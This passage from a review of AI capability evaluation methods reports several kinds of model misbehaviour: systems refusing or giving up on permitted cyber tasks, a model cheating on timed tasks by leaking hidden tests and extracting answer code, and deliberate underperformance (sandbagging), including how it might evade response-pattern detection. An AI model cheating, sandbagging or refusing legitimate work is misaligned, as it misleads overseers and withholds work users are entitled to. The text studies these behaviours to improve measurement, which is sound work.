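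The ± figures show that one average gain can't describe every system. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath amounts to solving only 1.4 more of the 12 problems. Splitting the budget into ten short runs instead of one long run also has uneven effects. Three of the newest systems did worse on FrontierMath with the short runs, presumably because each one ended too early.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the system learned whether it was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. One correct submission counts as success even if the system later replaces it, so the scores are realistic only if someone can recognise a correct answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much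 of the loss on some benchmarks.

The right scoring rule depends on the attack. An intruder can see whether a password works, so counting any correct attempt as a success is reasonable. Someone following a laboratory protocol may not find out that a step was wrong until weeks later, and a rule that counts the best of many answers would then overstate the danger.

The study fitted regressions to separate three kinds of progress between generations of systems: solving new tasks, solving them with fewer tokens, and solving them more reliably. The researchers checked whether their results depended on which tasks they chose by refitting the model to tasks that every system had solved. This check is useful but doesn't test whether the regressions reproduce the variation between runs. They also counted a task as newly solved only if at least two of the independent runs succeeded. A task with a true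 success rate of 10% would meet this standard in only 8% of five-run tests, although a persistent attacker could well succeed at it.

### Fine-tuning when the true ability is known

In an ordinary evaluation, nobody knows what the best elicitation procedure would achieve. Researchers can create a test with a known answer, as in a simulation study, by training an AI system to hide one of its abilities. The system performs poorly unless the prompt contains a password, and its score with the password shows its true ability. Evaluators then try to recover that score without the password.

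*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used this design to test fine-tuning. Even training the locked system on a weaker system's answers made it more accurate than the weaker system. This suggests that the training recovered hidden ability instead of only teaching the locked system to copy.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five systems, two that hid an ability and three that did not, and another team tried to tell them apart. The rules required a hidden gap of at least 10 percentage points on some task, confirmed over 100 samples with McNemar's test, which compares paired results. The second team classified only one system correctly using prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activity, and two when it could also train the systems.

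Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the ability than at detecting that a system had hidden it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both systems, whereas prompting was unreliable. But training on demonstrations of other tasks did not work, and neither did training the systems not to refuse. Evaluators may therefore need a correct solution to the same kind of task, which they may not have for the most difficult attacks.

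The method worked on both systems tested, but two systems are very little data. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval for the method's success rate runs from 29% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say that their experiment can't support quantitative guarantees, and that systems with a trained-in password may be easier to unlock than ones that hide an ability for other reasons. Both systems came from the same language model. The training sometimes improved systems that were hiding nothing, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove concealment. Whether a system was hiding an ability matters less for a risk estimate, because an attacker who can fine-tune the system benefits either way.

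Fine-tuning can also improve a system that has not hidden any capability. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), training the language model Qwen3-14B on cyber tasks raised its success rate on the NYU CTF benchmark from 2.0% to 7.7% with one attempt, and from 3.0% to 9.6% with two. If all tasks shared a success rate of 7.7%, as the single-rate model assumes, two independent attempts would succeed on 14.8% of tasks, well above the 9.6% observed.

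The same figures imply that the trained system's successes come mostly from a small group of tasks that it solves fairly reliably, so extra attempts add little. If θ is a task's success rate and runs are independent given θ, the average chance of at least one success in two attempts is 2 × mean(θ) − mean(θ²). This puts the mean of θ² at 5.8% after training. Dividing it by the mean of θ, 7.7%, gives the chance that a second run succeeds on a task where the first one did. That chance is about 75%, compared with about 50% before training.

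### What the protocols make it possible to check

AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. It asks researchers to establish a baseline, state the type of analysis, run a pilot, and keep information about the test tasks from leaking into development. Researchers should also try every prompting technique that could help, and report failed attempts at elicitation as well as successful ones. The protocol covers obvious faults too, such as a tool that doesn't work. AISI treats the parts of the work that rely more on intuition as norms that are still evolving.

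In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gave more detailed recommendations. It asks evaluators to use separate tasks for tuning and final testing, and to record every change they make to the procedure, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. It also asks them to record discarded settings and keep complete logs of inputs and outputs, labelled with the AI system's version and provider. The recommendations don't formally cover agent evaluations, but the network says that many of the practices apply to them.

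A baseline on the same tasks lets evaluators estimate the effect of a procedure and, if each task has several runs, how much that effect varies between tasks. Stating the analysis in advance prevents them from choosing a test quantity after seeing which ones look good. If they keep the results for discarded prompts, they can simulate the whole search and correct for selection error. With logs of token use, they can calculate success at every budget smaller than the one they ran. They could then, for example, fit a curve to the first 10 million tokens and test its prediction for 50 million.

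Evaluators can use the reserved tasks for a held-out check, but its strength depends on how many tasks they reserve. The International Network's recommended split would leave 14 to 21 of AISI's 71 cyber tasks for the final test, but only two or three in an evaluation with ten tasks. A check on three tasks could detect only a gross failure. In small evaluations, evaluators can make better use of the data by leaving out each task in turn, provided they repeat the tuning each time.

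Published work rarely describes the elicitation procedure in enough detail to analyse its effect on scores. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 academic papers from 2022 to 2026 that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts it examined gave the evaluation date. Of the full texts on systems with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% said whether it was switched on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Developers' reports and leaderboards have similar gaps. The AISI study of inference compute reviewed 61 sources of benchmark scores and found that 69% gave no token budget and 56% did not say how many times each task was run.

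The median paper in the audit tested a system 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, on a capability index published by the research group Epoch AI. For the 746 papers that stated their evaluation date and tested a system included in the index, the gap was 3.52 points, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates. *Frontier Lag* shows that many papers can't support claims about current AI systems, but because it did not repeat any evaluations, it doesn't show that their conclusions would change with a better system or procedure.

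### Lower bounds and upper estimates

Evaluators disagree about what a well-elicited score means. Some treat it as only a lower bound, because someone may later find a better procedure. AISI's cyber results are good evidence for this view. Its researchers warn that a system with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could move it across a safety threshold. AISI also describes the results of its budget experiments as a conservative lower bound, since the experiments used one simple kind of agent software and no elaborate search.

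The opposing view is that careful elicitation can support a usable upper estimate. Developers need one to justify releasing a system, because a lower bound cannot show that the system is below a threshold. The password experiments suggest that fine-tuning can recover even an ability that a system has learned to hide. The METR researcher who compared agent software gave a rough upper estimate, doubting that a version of GPT-5 built for Codex would have more than twice the time horizon. The International Network takes a middle position, noting that elicitation does not always have to aim for the upper limit.

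No finite set of experiments covers every possible elicitation procedure, so the results give only a lower bound on what a system can do with unrestricted effort. But risk assessments usually concern a particular kind of attacker with limited money, skill and time, and for them an upper estimate can be reasonable. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by testing whether systems stop solving new tasks as the budget grows. Such a plateau would support an upper estimate for attackers who use similar software, as long as the runs did not stop for some other reason.

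The evaluators' effort also has to be comparable with the attacker's. Suppose evaluators try n procedures and an attacker tries m others of the same kind. If all of them are exchangeable and no two are equally good, the probability that the attacker has the best one is m / (n + m). After evaluators try ten procedures, an attacker who tries one more has a 9% chance of beating all ten, and an attacker who tries 90 more has a 90% chance. The evaluators would have to try 90 procedures to keep that chance at 10% against an attacker who tries ten. The calculation covers only procedures of the kind the evaluators tried, so results from 90 prompts provide no upper estimate for an attacker who can fine-tune the system.

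## What run records reveal that scores hide

A statistical model can reproduce a table of successes and failures almost perfectly and still misstate an AI system's ability, because the table does not show why each run ended as it did. A system may fail because it refused the task, ran out of tokens, or did badly on purpose, or because the task was broken. It may succeed because it found the answer key. In data simulated from the fitted model, all of these appear as ordinary successes and failures.

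Task D from the five-task example failed in all ten runs, which gave an upper bound of 28% on its success rate. If the run records show that the system refused to attempt the task in three of those runs, the seven remaining failures give a bound of 37%. With eight refusals the bound is 71%, and with ten it is 97.5%, which is the bound from the uniform prior alone. The score table is identical in all these cases, so a posterior predictive check on it gives the same result.

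### Runs in which the system stopped trying

In October 2025, UK AISI published *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an analysis of 6,390 run records from its private cyber tasks. Nine AI systems from two unnamed developers had attempted 71 tasks ten times each. The researchers first read a sample of failed runs on ten tasks. Then they counted messages and tool calls across all the records, searched for telltale phrases, and had a language model label individual messages in a subset of the records.

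One system, B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs. The records of those runs were about 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were refusals, mostly entered through the tool for submitting answers. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 runs. Another system refused in 10% of its runs, and 31% of its records contained a usage-policy warning. Three others tended to give up partway. On tasks they had not solved, they used 20% to 60% of their messages to declare the task impossible, ask for more information, or give instructions to a nonexistent user.

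The agent software stopped a run only when the system submitted the correct answer or reached a token or context limit. Every failed run therefore ended at a limit, and "budget exhausted" does not explain why it failed. B4 had spent much of its budget refusing, while another system might have been close to a solution.

UK AISI did not recalculate the success rates and considers it unclear whether the systems would have solved more tasks without these faults. The study shows that many failures were uninformative, but not how far the scores were from the systems' real abilities. Excluding the refusals would not settle this, because the refused attempts, if completed, might have succeeded less often than the others. Whether a refusal should count as a failure also depends on the attacker, since someone who can get around refusals can use whatever ability the system has.

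### Broken tasks that look like hard ones

For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of records from public agent benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from evaluators such as METR and AISI. They divide the causes of wrong capability scores into those that raise the score and those that lower it. Scores are too high when a system looks up the answers, takes a shortcut or tampers with the scoring code. They are too low when tools are missing, the grader rejects correct answers, or the system refuses or deliberately underperforms.

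These errors can be large. A scoring bug in one of METR's task sets caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict numerical limits on another benchmark caused a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. In one cyber evaluation, installing missing Python packages alone raised performance by 10%.

Kirgis and colleagues then examined τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer and must follow a policy document. Using results from 13 AI systems, they looked for tasks that almost every system failed and tasks that more capable systems failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models judged whether the failed runs should have been scored as failures, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

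Half of the tasks, 25 in all, were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing them all raised the average share of tasks that a system passed five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that systems passed the faulty tasks five times in a row only about 1.6% of the time. In a score table, such tasks look very difficult, and a beta-binomial or zero-inflated model would fit them well. But the doubling is approximate. The procedure examined only failed runs, so it could find tasks that were unfairly hard but not ones that were unfairly easy. If the researchers mistakenly excluded any sound but difficult tasks, that would also have raised the average. An earlier review by another team reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks.

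Evaluators can look for some broken tasks without reading run records. An item response model assumes that more capable systems are more likely to succeed at every task, so the gap in success rate between stronger and weaker systems on each task is a suitable test quantity. If the weaker systems do clearly better, that suggests the task is faulty. If every system fails a task, this check can't show whether the task is broken or very hard.

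### Three time horizons from one set of runs

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tested before release on its time-horizon tasks. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public system it had run with the same agent software. It defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

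The estimated time horizon depends mostly on how METR treats these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the success rate means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Share of all runs solved within the rules |
| Runs dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Share solved among runs without detected cheating |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – | Share of all runs that pass by any means |

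The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. For comparison, reasonable changes to METR's curve moved the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5.

The three treatments measure different quantities. Let s be the share of runs that the system solves honestly, c the share in which it cheats successfully, and f the share that fail without cheating, so that the three add up to one. The success rates are then

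cheating counts as failure: s

runs dropped: s / (s + f)

cheating counts as success: s + c

A system might solve four of ten runs honestly, cheat in four and fail in two. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count the cheating runs as failures, 67% if they exclude them and 80% if they count them as successes. Each treatment produces a different data set, and a statistical model could fit all three equally well. A posterior predictive check compares replicated data with whichever data set the evaluators have built, so it cannot help them choose a treatment.

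Dropping runs with cheating assumes that they would otherwise have gone like the other runs of the same task. If the system cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of those runs would have failed, and dropping them makes the system look more capable than it is. Dropping runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, but no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

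An unforeseen route to a solution should count as success only if it also exists outside the test. Real attackers break rules too, and step-by-step estimates were too low because they gave no credit for routes the evaluators had not foreseen. But while a system that skips an unnecessary step could do so elsewhere, it can copy an expected answer only where someone has left one. Kirgis and colleagues likewise argue that an evaluation should predict performance in practice, not merely record a win. Extracting hidden source code still takes skill that an intruder could use, so a cyber risk assessment could reasonably count it as evidence of that skill while counting the original programming task as unsolved.

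METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems on software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so its judgement did not depend on choosing one of the three horizons. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

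METR also believes that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a system cheats, so different instructions could change all three estimates.

### Underperformance and unusual response patterns

A system that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, produces no false successes for reviewers to find, but its written reasoning may reveal the intention. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. The same review found many cases of cheating. Such evidence is useful only if evaluators have access to the reasoning, and its reliability depends on how candid that reasoning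 is.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, look for signs in the answers alone. They fitted item response models to the answers of 192 AI systems on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in total. Most of the benchmarks test whether a system refuses harmful requests. Others test whether it answers harmless ones or tells the truth. Their formula is

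logit(p_mj) = k_j × (a_m − d_j)

where p_mj is the probability that system m gives the desired answer to question j, a_m and d_j are ability and difficulty as before, and k_j controls how sharply the probability rises with ability. A system that fails easy questions but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score is ordinary. The person-fit statistic measures this:

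l_z = (L − expected L) / standard deviation of L

Here L is the log-likelihood of the system's answers at its estimated ability. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of passing each of five easy questions and a 10% chance of passing each of five hard ones. If it passes only the five easy ones, l_z is about 1.1. If it passes two easy questions and three hard ones, its score is still five out of ten, but l_z is about −5.3. Computing l_z is in effect a posterior predictive check on one system, with the likelihood of its answers as the test quantity.

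To test the method, the researchers prompted systems to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. Some prompts applied to every question, some only to the system's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the threshold for suspicion so that 10% of 171 ordinary systems would fall below it.

| Prompted caution | Detected by response pattern |
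|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 runs |
| Trigger phrase only | 29 of 30 runs |
| Every question | 11 of 31 runs |

A system that is cautious on every question answers much like one with a different level of ability, so its response pattern usually seems normal. A second test compares the system's ability on 40 questions with an earlier estimate. It caught 84% of these cautious runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs under each kind of prompt.

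The false-alarm rate limits how much can be concluded from a single flag. If one system in fifty were underperforming selectively and the test caught 90% of such cases, only about one flag in six would be correct. The experiment also differs considerably from a dangerous-capability evaluation. The prompted systems refused more, which raised their estimated ability on the refusal benchmark, whereas a system hiding a dangerous skill would lower its score.

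A less naive system could defeat the response-pattern test by failing the tasks that a weaker system would fail. If its answers follow the item response model exactly, but at a lower ability, checks on the score table will flag it no more often than their usual false-alarm rate. Comparing the result with an earlier ability estimate helps only if the system was trying at the time, and a new system has no earlier estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their tests would catch a system trained to evade them. To detect such a system, evaluators would need evidence from outside the score table, such as the system's reasoning or the results of fine-tuning it.

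Response patterns are more promising for the simpler problem of detecting whether a provider has changed the system behind an interface. The researchers collected answers to 500 questions from 16 interfaces and matched them with earlier answers. They identified 13 of 14 distinct systems, and the remaining two entries appeared to be the same system under two names.

The comparison needs a baseline because a system does not always repeat its own answers. Repeated collections typically disagreed on 2.8% of questions with one grader, but on 25% with a more sensitive grader on another benchmark. On that second benchmark, one interface disagreed with its answers from two months earlier on 33.6% of questions. The researchers infer a change because resampling gave a baseline of only 2.0% in that case. The 33.6% would have been much weaker evidence against the typical baseline of 25%.

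### Failures recorded by cause

Evaluators can build the causes into the statistical model by giving each run one of several outcomes, such as solved, failed after a real attempt, refused, cheated, or stopped by a fault. For task t with n_t runs, a simple version is

y_t ~ Multinomial(n_t, π_t)

π_t ~ Dirichlet(α_1, …, α_K)

where y_t contains the number of runs with each outcome, π_t contains their probabilities, and the α values describe how those probabilities vary between tasks. Merging every outcome except "solved" turns this into the beta-binomial. A good beta-binomial fit to the scores is therefore compatible with any division of the remaining runs among the causes.

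Another version follows the order of events. If e is the probability that the system attempts the task, c the probability that it then cheats successfully, and θ its success rate in the other attempts, the probability of a passing score is

P(pass) = e × (c + (1 − c) × θ)

A system that attempts the task in half its runs and solves 80% of those passes 40% of the time. So does a system that always tries and succeeds in 40% of runs, and one that passes by cheating in a quarter of its runs and solves 20% of the rest. The score table cannot distinguish these systems. If the run records give the cause of each outcome, evaluators can estimate the probabilities of attempting, cheating and solving, each from its own counts.

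If a system is still working when it runs out of tokens, the run shows only that success would have taken more than the budget. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Its contribution to the likelihood is the probability of needing more tokens than the budget, rather than the probability of never succeeding.

Once causes are recorded, evaluators can check assumptions that they could not check from scores alone. They can test whether refusals occur at random by simulating them at one common rate. If the rate is 30%, a task should have ten refusals in ten runs about six times in a million. Even a few such tasks would show that refusals depend on the task, so the attempted tasks would not fairly represent the rest. Evaluators can also compare how often cheating occurs at each task length in the real and replicated data. If cheating becomes more common on longer tasks, dropping those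 runs removes data that is most important for estimating the time horizon.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. Cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed runs has not inflated the score. But a behaviour that is more common in failed runs did not necessarily cause the failures, since a system may behave differently once it is stuck.

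The most direct way to check how the cheating runs should be classified is to remove the opportunity to cheat and run the task again. In the earlier ten-run example, a success rate near 40% would suggest that the system had cheated when it could not solve the task. A rate near 67% would suggest that cheating was unrelated to whether it could solve the task. A rate near 80% would suggest that it had cheated on runs it could have solved anyway. Ten new runs would be too few to distinguish 67% from 80%.

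### Errors by automated graders

Nobody can read thousands of long records in full, so language models often assign both scores and causes, and their mistakes enter the data. If a grader accepts a share g of correct solutions and a share h of wrong ones, the observed success rate is

r = g × θ + h × (1 − θ)

Suppose a system solves a fraction θ = 1% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the grader accepts 95% of correct solutions and a fraction h = 3% of wrong ones. The observed success rate is then 3.9%, and about three quarters of the recorded successes are grading errors. A model fitted to those scores could still pass every check. Evaluators can estimate θ from the observed rate and the grader's error rates, but the estimate is very sensitive to h when successes are rare. If they believed h was 2%, they would estimate θ at 2.1%, about twice its true value.

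An item response model can sometimes reveal a lenient grader. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried adding to the model a minimum probability that even the weakest system succeeds on a question. By one common measure of fit, this improved the model on only one of the eight benchmarks, HarmBench, plausibly because its grader is lenient on some questions. The same pattern could come from questions that weak systems actually get right, so someone has to read the answers to tell which explanation is correct.

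Language models also make mistakes when they label causes. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers had identified by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Discarding every task that GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 sound ones. The researchers' labels may be wrong too, since the earlier human review agreed with them on only 20 of the 25.

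The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses three language models to review each record. It averages their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 and reports a detection when the average is 5 or more (CAISI, 2025). Averaging reduces errors the reviewers make independently, but not errors they share. AISI recommends checking a sample of automated labels against the correct labels, with several human annotators where labels require judgement. Kirgis and colleagues add that this sample should be separate from the records used to write the labelling instructions, for the same reason that evaluators keep test tasks separate from tuning tasks.

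Grader error could also bias the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under its standard method, METR counts any cheating it fails to detect as an honest success, which would make even the 11.3-hour estimate too high. Honest solutions wrongly labelled as cheating would make it too low. Allowing for both errors would widen the estimate's interval.

### Differences between successful runs

Run records can also distinguish between systems that all succeed, as the two newest systems did in every completed run on Zero Energy. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with older results in science, mathematics, coding and cyber security. The researchers took tasks that the three best systems of one half-year had all solved, and gave a language model only the successful records of newer systems on those tasks. They had this model compare the records in pairs, then used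 its judgements to predict each newer system's ability on harder tasks.

For 16 systems, assuming the average ability of the older systems gave a squared error 5.3 times as large as these predictions did. In the cyber tasks, hiding either the reasoning or the tool calls almost quadrupled the error, so the method is much less useful when a provider withholds the reasoning.

The method's accuracy also varied over time. In mathematics and science, the paired comparisons did no better than the simple average in four of ten periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning systems of early 2025. The method learns from older systems how a run record relates to ability, and that relationship can change when a new kind of system solves tasks differently.

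## From a well-fitting model to a risk estimate

A statistical model that passes every check still describes only how often an AI system succeeds at a certain kind of task under a certain elicitation procedure. A statement about harm also depends on who would use the system, how often they would try, what else they would need, and how success in the test relates to success in real use. Risk analysts often combine such factors in a product:

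expected harm per year = N × a × p × D

Here N is the number of people or groups who attempt a certain kind of attack, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a success.

An evaluation mainly helps to estimate p, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and it covers only part of p. Suppose an AI system produces a sound plan in 60% of runs, and an attacker with a sound plan carries it out successfully 5% of the time. Then p is 3%. More runs and a better statistical model could make the 60% more certain, but the 5% has to be estimated from other evidence.

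The attacker might also have succeeded without AI. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the difference that the AI system makes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the uplift ratio as people's performance with the AI system divided by their performance with conventional tools such as web search. Measuring this ratio requires a trial with human participants, so testing the AI system alone isn't enough.

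### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 76 used the internet alone, and 77 used the internet plus the leading AI systems of summer 2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The preregistered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

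The table shows the success rates. Those for individual tasks follow from the published ratios and differences.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
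| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only nine people did in total. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

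For such results, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Their example is a fivefold improvement. The interval for the primary endpoint ends at 2.62, so the trial counts against a fivefold improvement for novices using these AI systems but doesn't rule out a twofold one.

### The Bayesian reanalysis and its checks

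Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the data. The model gives each participant a skill level and lets the effect of AI vary between tasks. For a new task of the same general kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the true ratio exceeds 1 is 85.5%.

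This is consistent with the primary result because the two analyses measure different things. The primary analysis compares how many people completed an entire sequence of tasks. The Bayesian estimate is for a typical single task and includes data from pipetting and RNA measurement as well as the core tasks. If one difficult task still stops people, AI could help with most tasks without increasing the number who finish. Molecular cloning may have been such a task, since the AI systems often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents.

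Hong and colleagues published three kinds of check on the Bayesian analysis. They confirmed that the sampling algorithm had converged, compared four statistical models by leave-one-out log score, and plotted the estimates from all four. The two models that included individual skill scored −309.0 and −310.8, and the two without it scored −362.7 and −364.9, so including skill clearly improves the predictions. But the chosen model beat the other model with skill by less than two points, and the two differ only in whether they share information between tasks. An estimate for a new task depends on that sharing and on how much we can learn from five tasks about the variation between tasks. Leave-one-out scoring of individual results tests predictions for tasks already in the trial, so it provides little evidence about predictions for new ones.

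The paper reports no posterior predictive check, although Hong and colleagues had already simulated data from the fit to calculate the ratios. An obvious quantity to check is the number of people who complete all three core tasks. The published rates are enough to try this on a simpler statistical model that treats success at each task as independent of success at the others. Multiplying the three rates in each group gives an expected 0.9 completions with the internet alone and 1.5 with AI, or 2.4 in all. The actual number was nine, which would happen in only about one in 1,000 trials if the simpler model were correct. A statistical model without individual skill therefore fails on the outcome that matters most. Simulations from the paper's model, which includes individual skill, would show whether including it raises the expected number enough.

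The rules of the trial suggest another test quantity. Participants could attempt virus production only after keeping cells alive in the cell culture task. The published description of the Bayesian model includes no such rule, so a simulated participant could fail cell culture completely and still produce virus.

Hong and colleagues also analyzed partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate and final steps, all except the final step of molecular cloning. For each task, they estimated a single odds ratio for getting further, which assumes that AI helps equally at every step. A single ratio can't represent an early lead that disappears at the end. The reversal in cloning is small enough to be due to chance, but comparing real and simulated progress at each step would test the assumption directly.

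Even if the model fit perfectly, these results would fall far short of an estimate of the risk of a biological attack. The researchers supplied the materials and a working laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, and newer AI systems may help more.

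### Risk models built on expert judgement

Nobody can run a randomised trial of real cyberattacks, so researchers ask experts to estimate many of the missing numbers. This is also called elicitation, but it differs from the capability elicitation discussed so far. Capability elicitation produces runs that anyone can score, and a successful run proves that the AI system can do the task at least once. Expert estimates are statements of belief, which may be too high or too low. Researchers try to reduce these errors with structured questions and discussion between experts, rather than the better prompts and larger token budgets used to elicit capabilities.

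*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) presents expert judgement as a necessary intermediate step because no formula directly links AI capabilities to risk. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is a ransomware attack on a small business by criminals ranked in the middle of a five-level scale of attackers.

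They first use incident data, case studies and an expert review to set a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then divide the attack into steps, such as gaining access and encrypting files, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply the probabilities of success at each step given success at the step before, as in the milestone method.

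Next, they describe AI capability by the hardest task a system can solve on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts each estimated how the ten factors would change at five levels of capability, making 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated everything again.

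The invented figures below show how the factors combine.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 40 | 50 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $4.0 million | $9.9 million |

No single factor rises by more than half, but expected harm becomes about 2.5 times as large. Errors multiply in the same way.

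To account for disagreement among experts, Murray and colleagues simulate the product many times, each time picking one expert at random and drawing every factor from that expert's estimates. This matters because an expert who expects a large effect on one factor may expect it on the others too. Suppose one expert thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 10%, and another thinks it doubles each of them. The product then grows by a factor of about 1.5 for the first expert and 16 for the second, for an average of 8.7. Averaging the two experts' estimates for each factor before multiplying would give only 5.8.

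Evaluation results enter this calculation as a capability level, which simplifies the underlying data. A system that solves the hardest task in four of ten runs would reach the top level in some attempts and not in others. The risk model can accept a probability for each level instead, so evaluators could supply a posterior distribution from a checked statistical model. The experts also had to assume that a system at a given level can solve every easier task. Evaluators can test that assumption by counting how often systems solve a hard task but fail an easier one.

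Murray and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI system playing five different experts. For the ransomware scenario, its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which examines how to evaluate such simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which simulated ratings were higher than human ones. So the direction of the error isn't predictable, and close agreement between simulated and human experts wouldn't prove that either group's estimates were right. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and publish them so that others can dispute specific ones.

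### Which links data can test

The laboratory trial was a rare chance to compare expert judgement with data. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

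| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate predictions. One trial with small groups of forecasters can't establish a general pattern, but it does show that a panel of specialists can be wrong by a large factor about a quantity much like those in the cyber risk models.

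Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. This forecast is almost impossible to check. If no such outbreak happens in 2028, that will be almost no evidence for a forecast of 0.1% over one of 0.3%, because the two forecasts gave that outcome probabilities of 99.9% and 99.7%.

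Other links lie between these extremes.

| Link | Data that could test it | What would remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| From tested tasks to similar tasks | Held-out tasks and families | Tasks unlike any in the evaluation |
| From the AI system to its users | Randomised trials | More skilled users and later systems |
| From benchmark level to attack success | Exercises on realistic networks | Levels that no system has reached |
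| Number of attackers and attempts | Records of common attacks | Attackers who appear only because of AI |
| Damage per success | Losses from past incidents | Harms without precedent |

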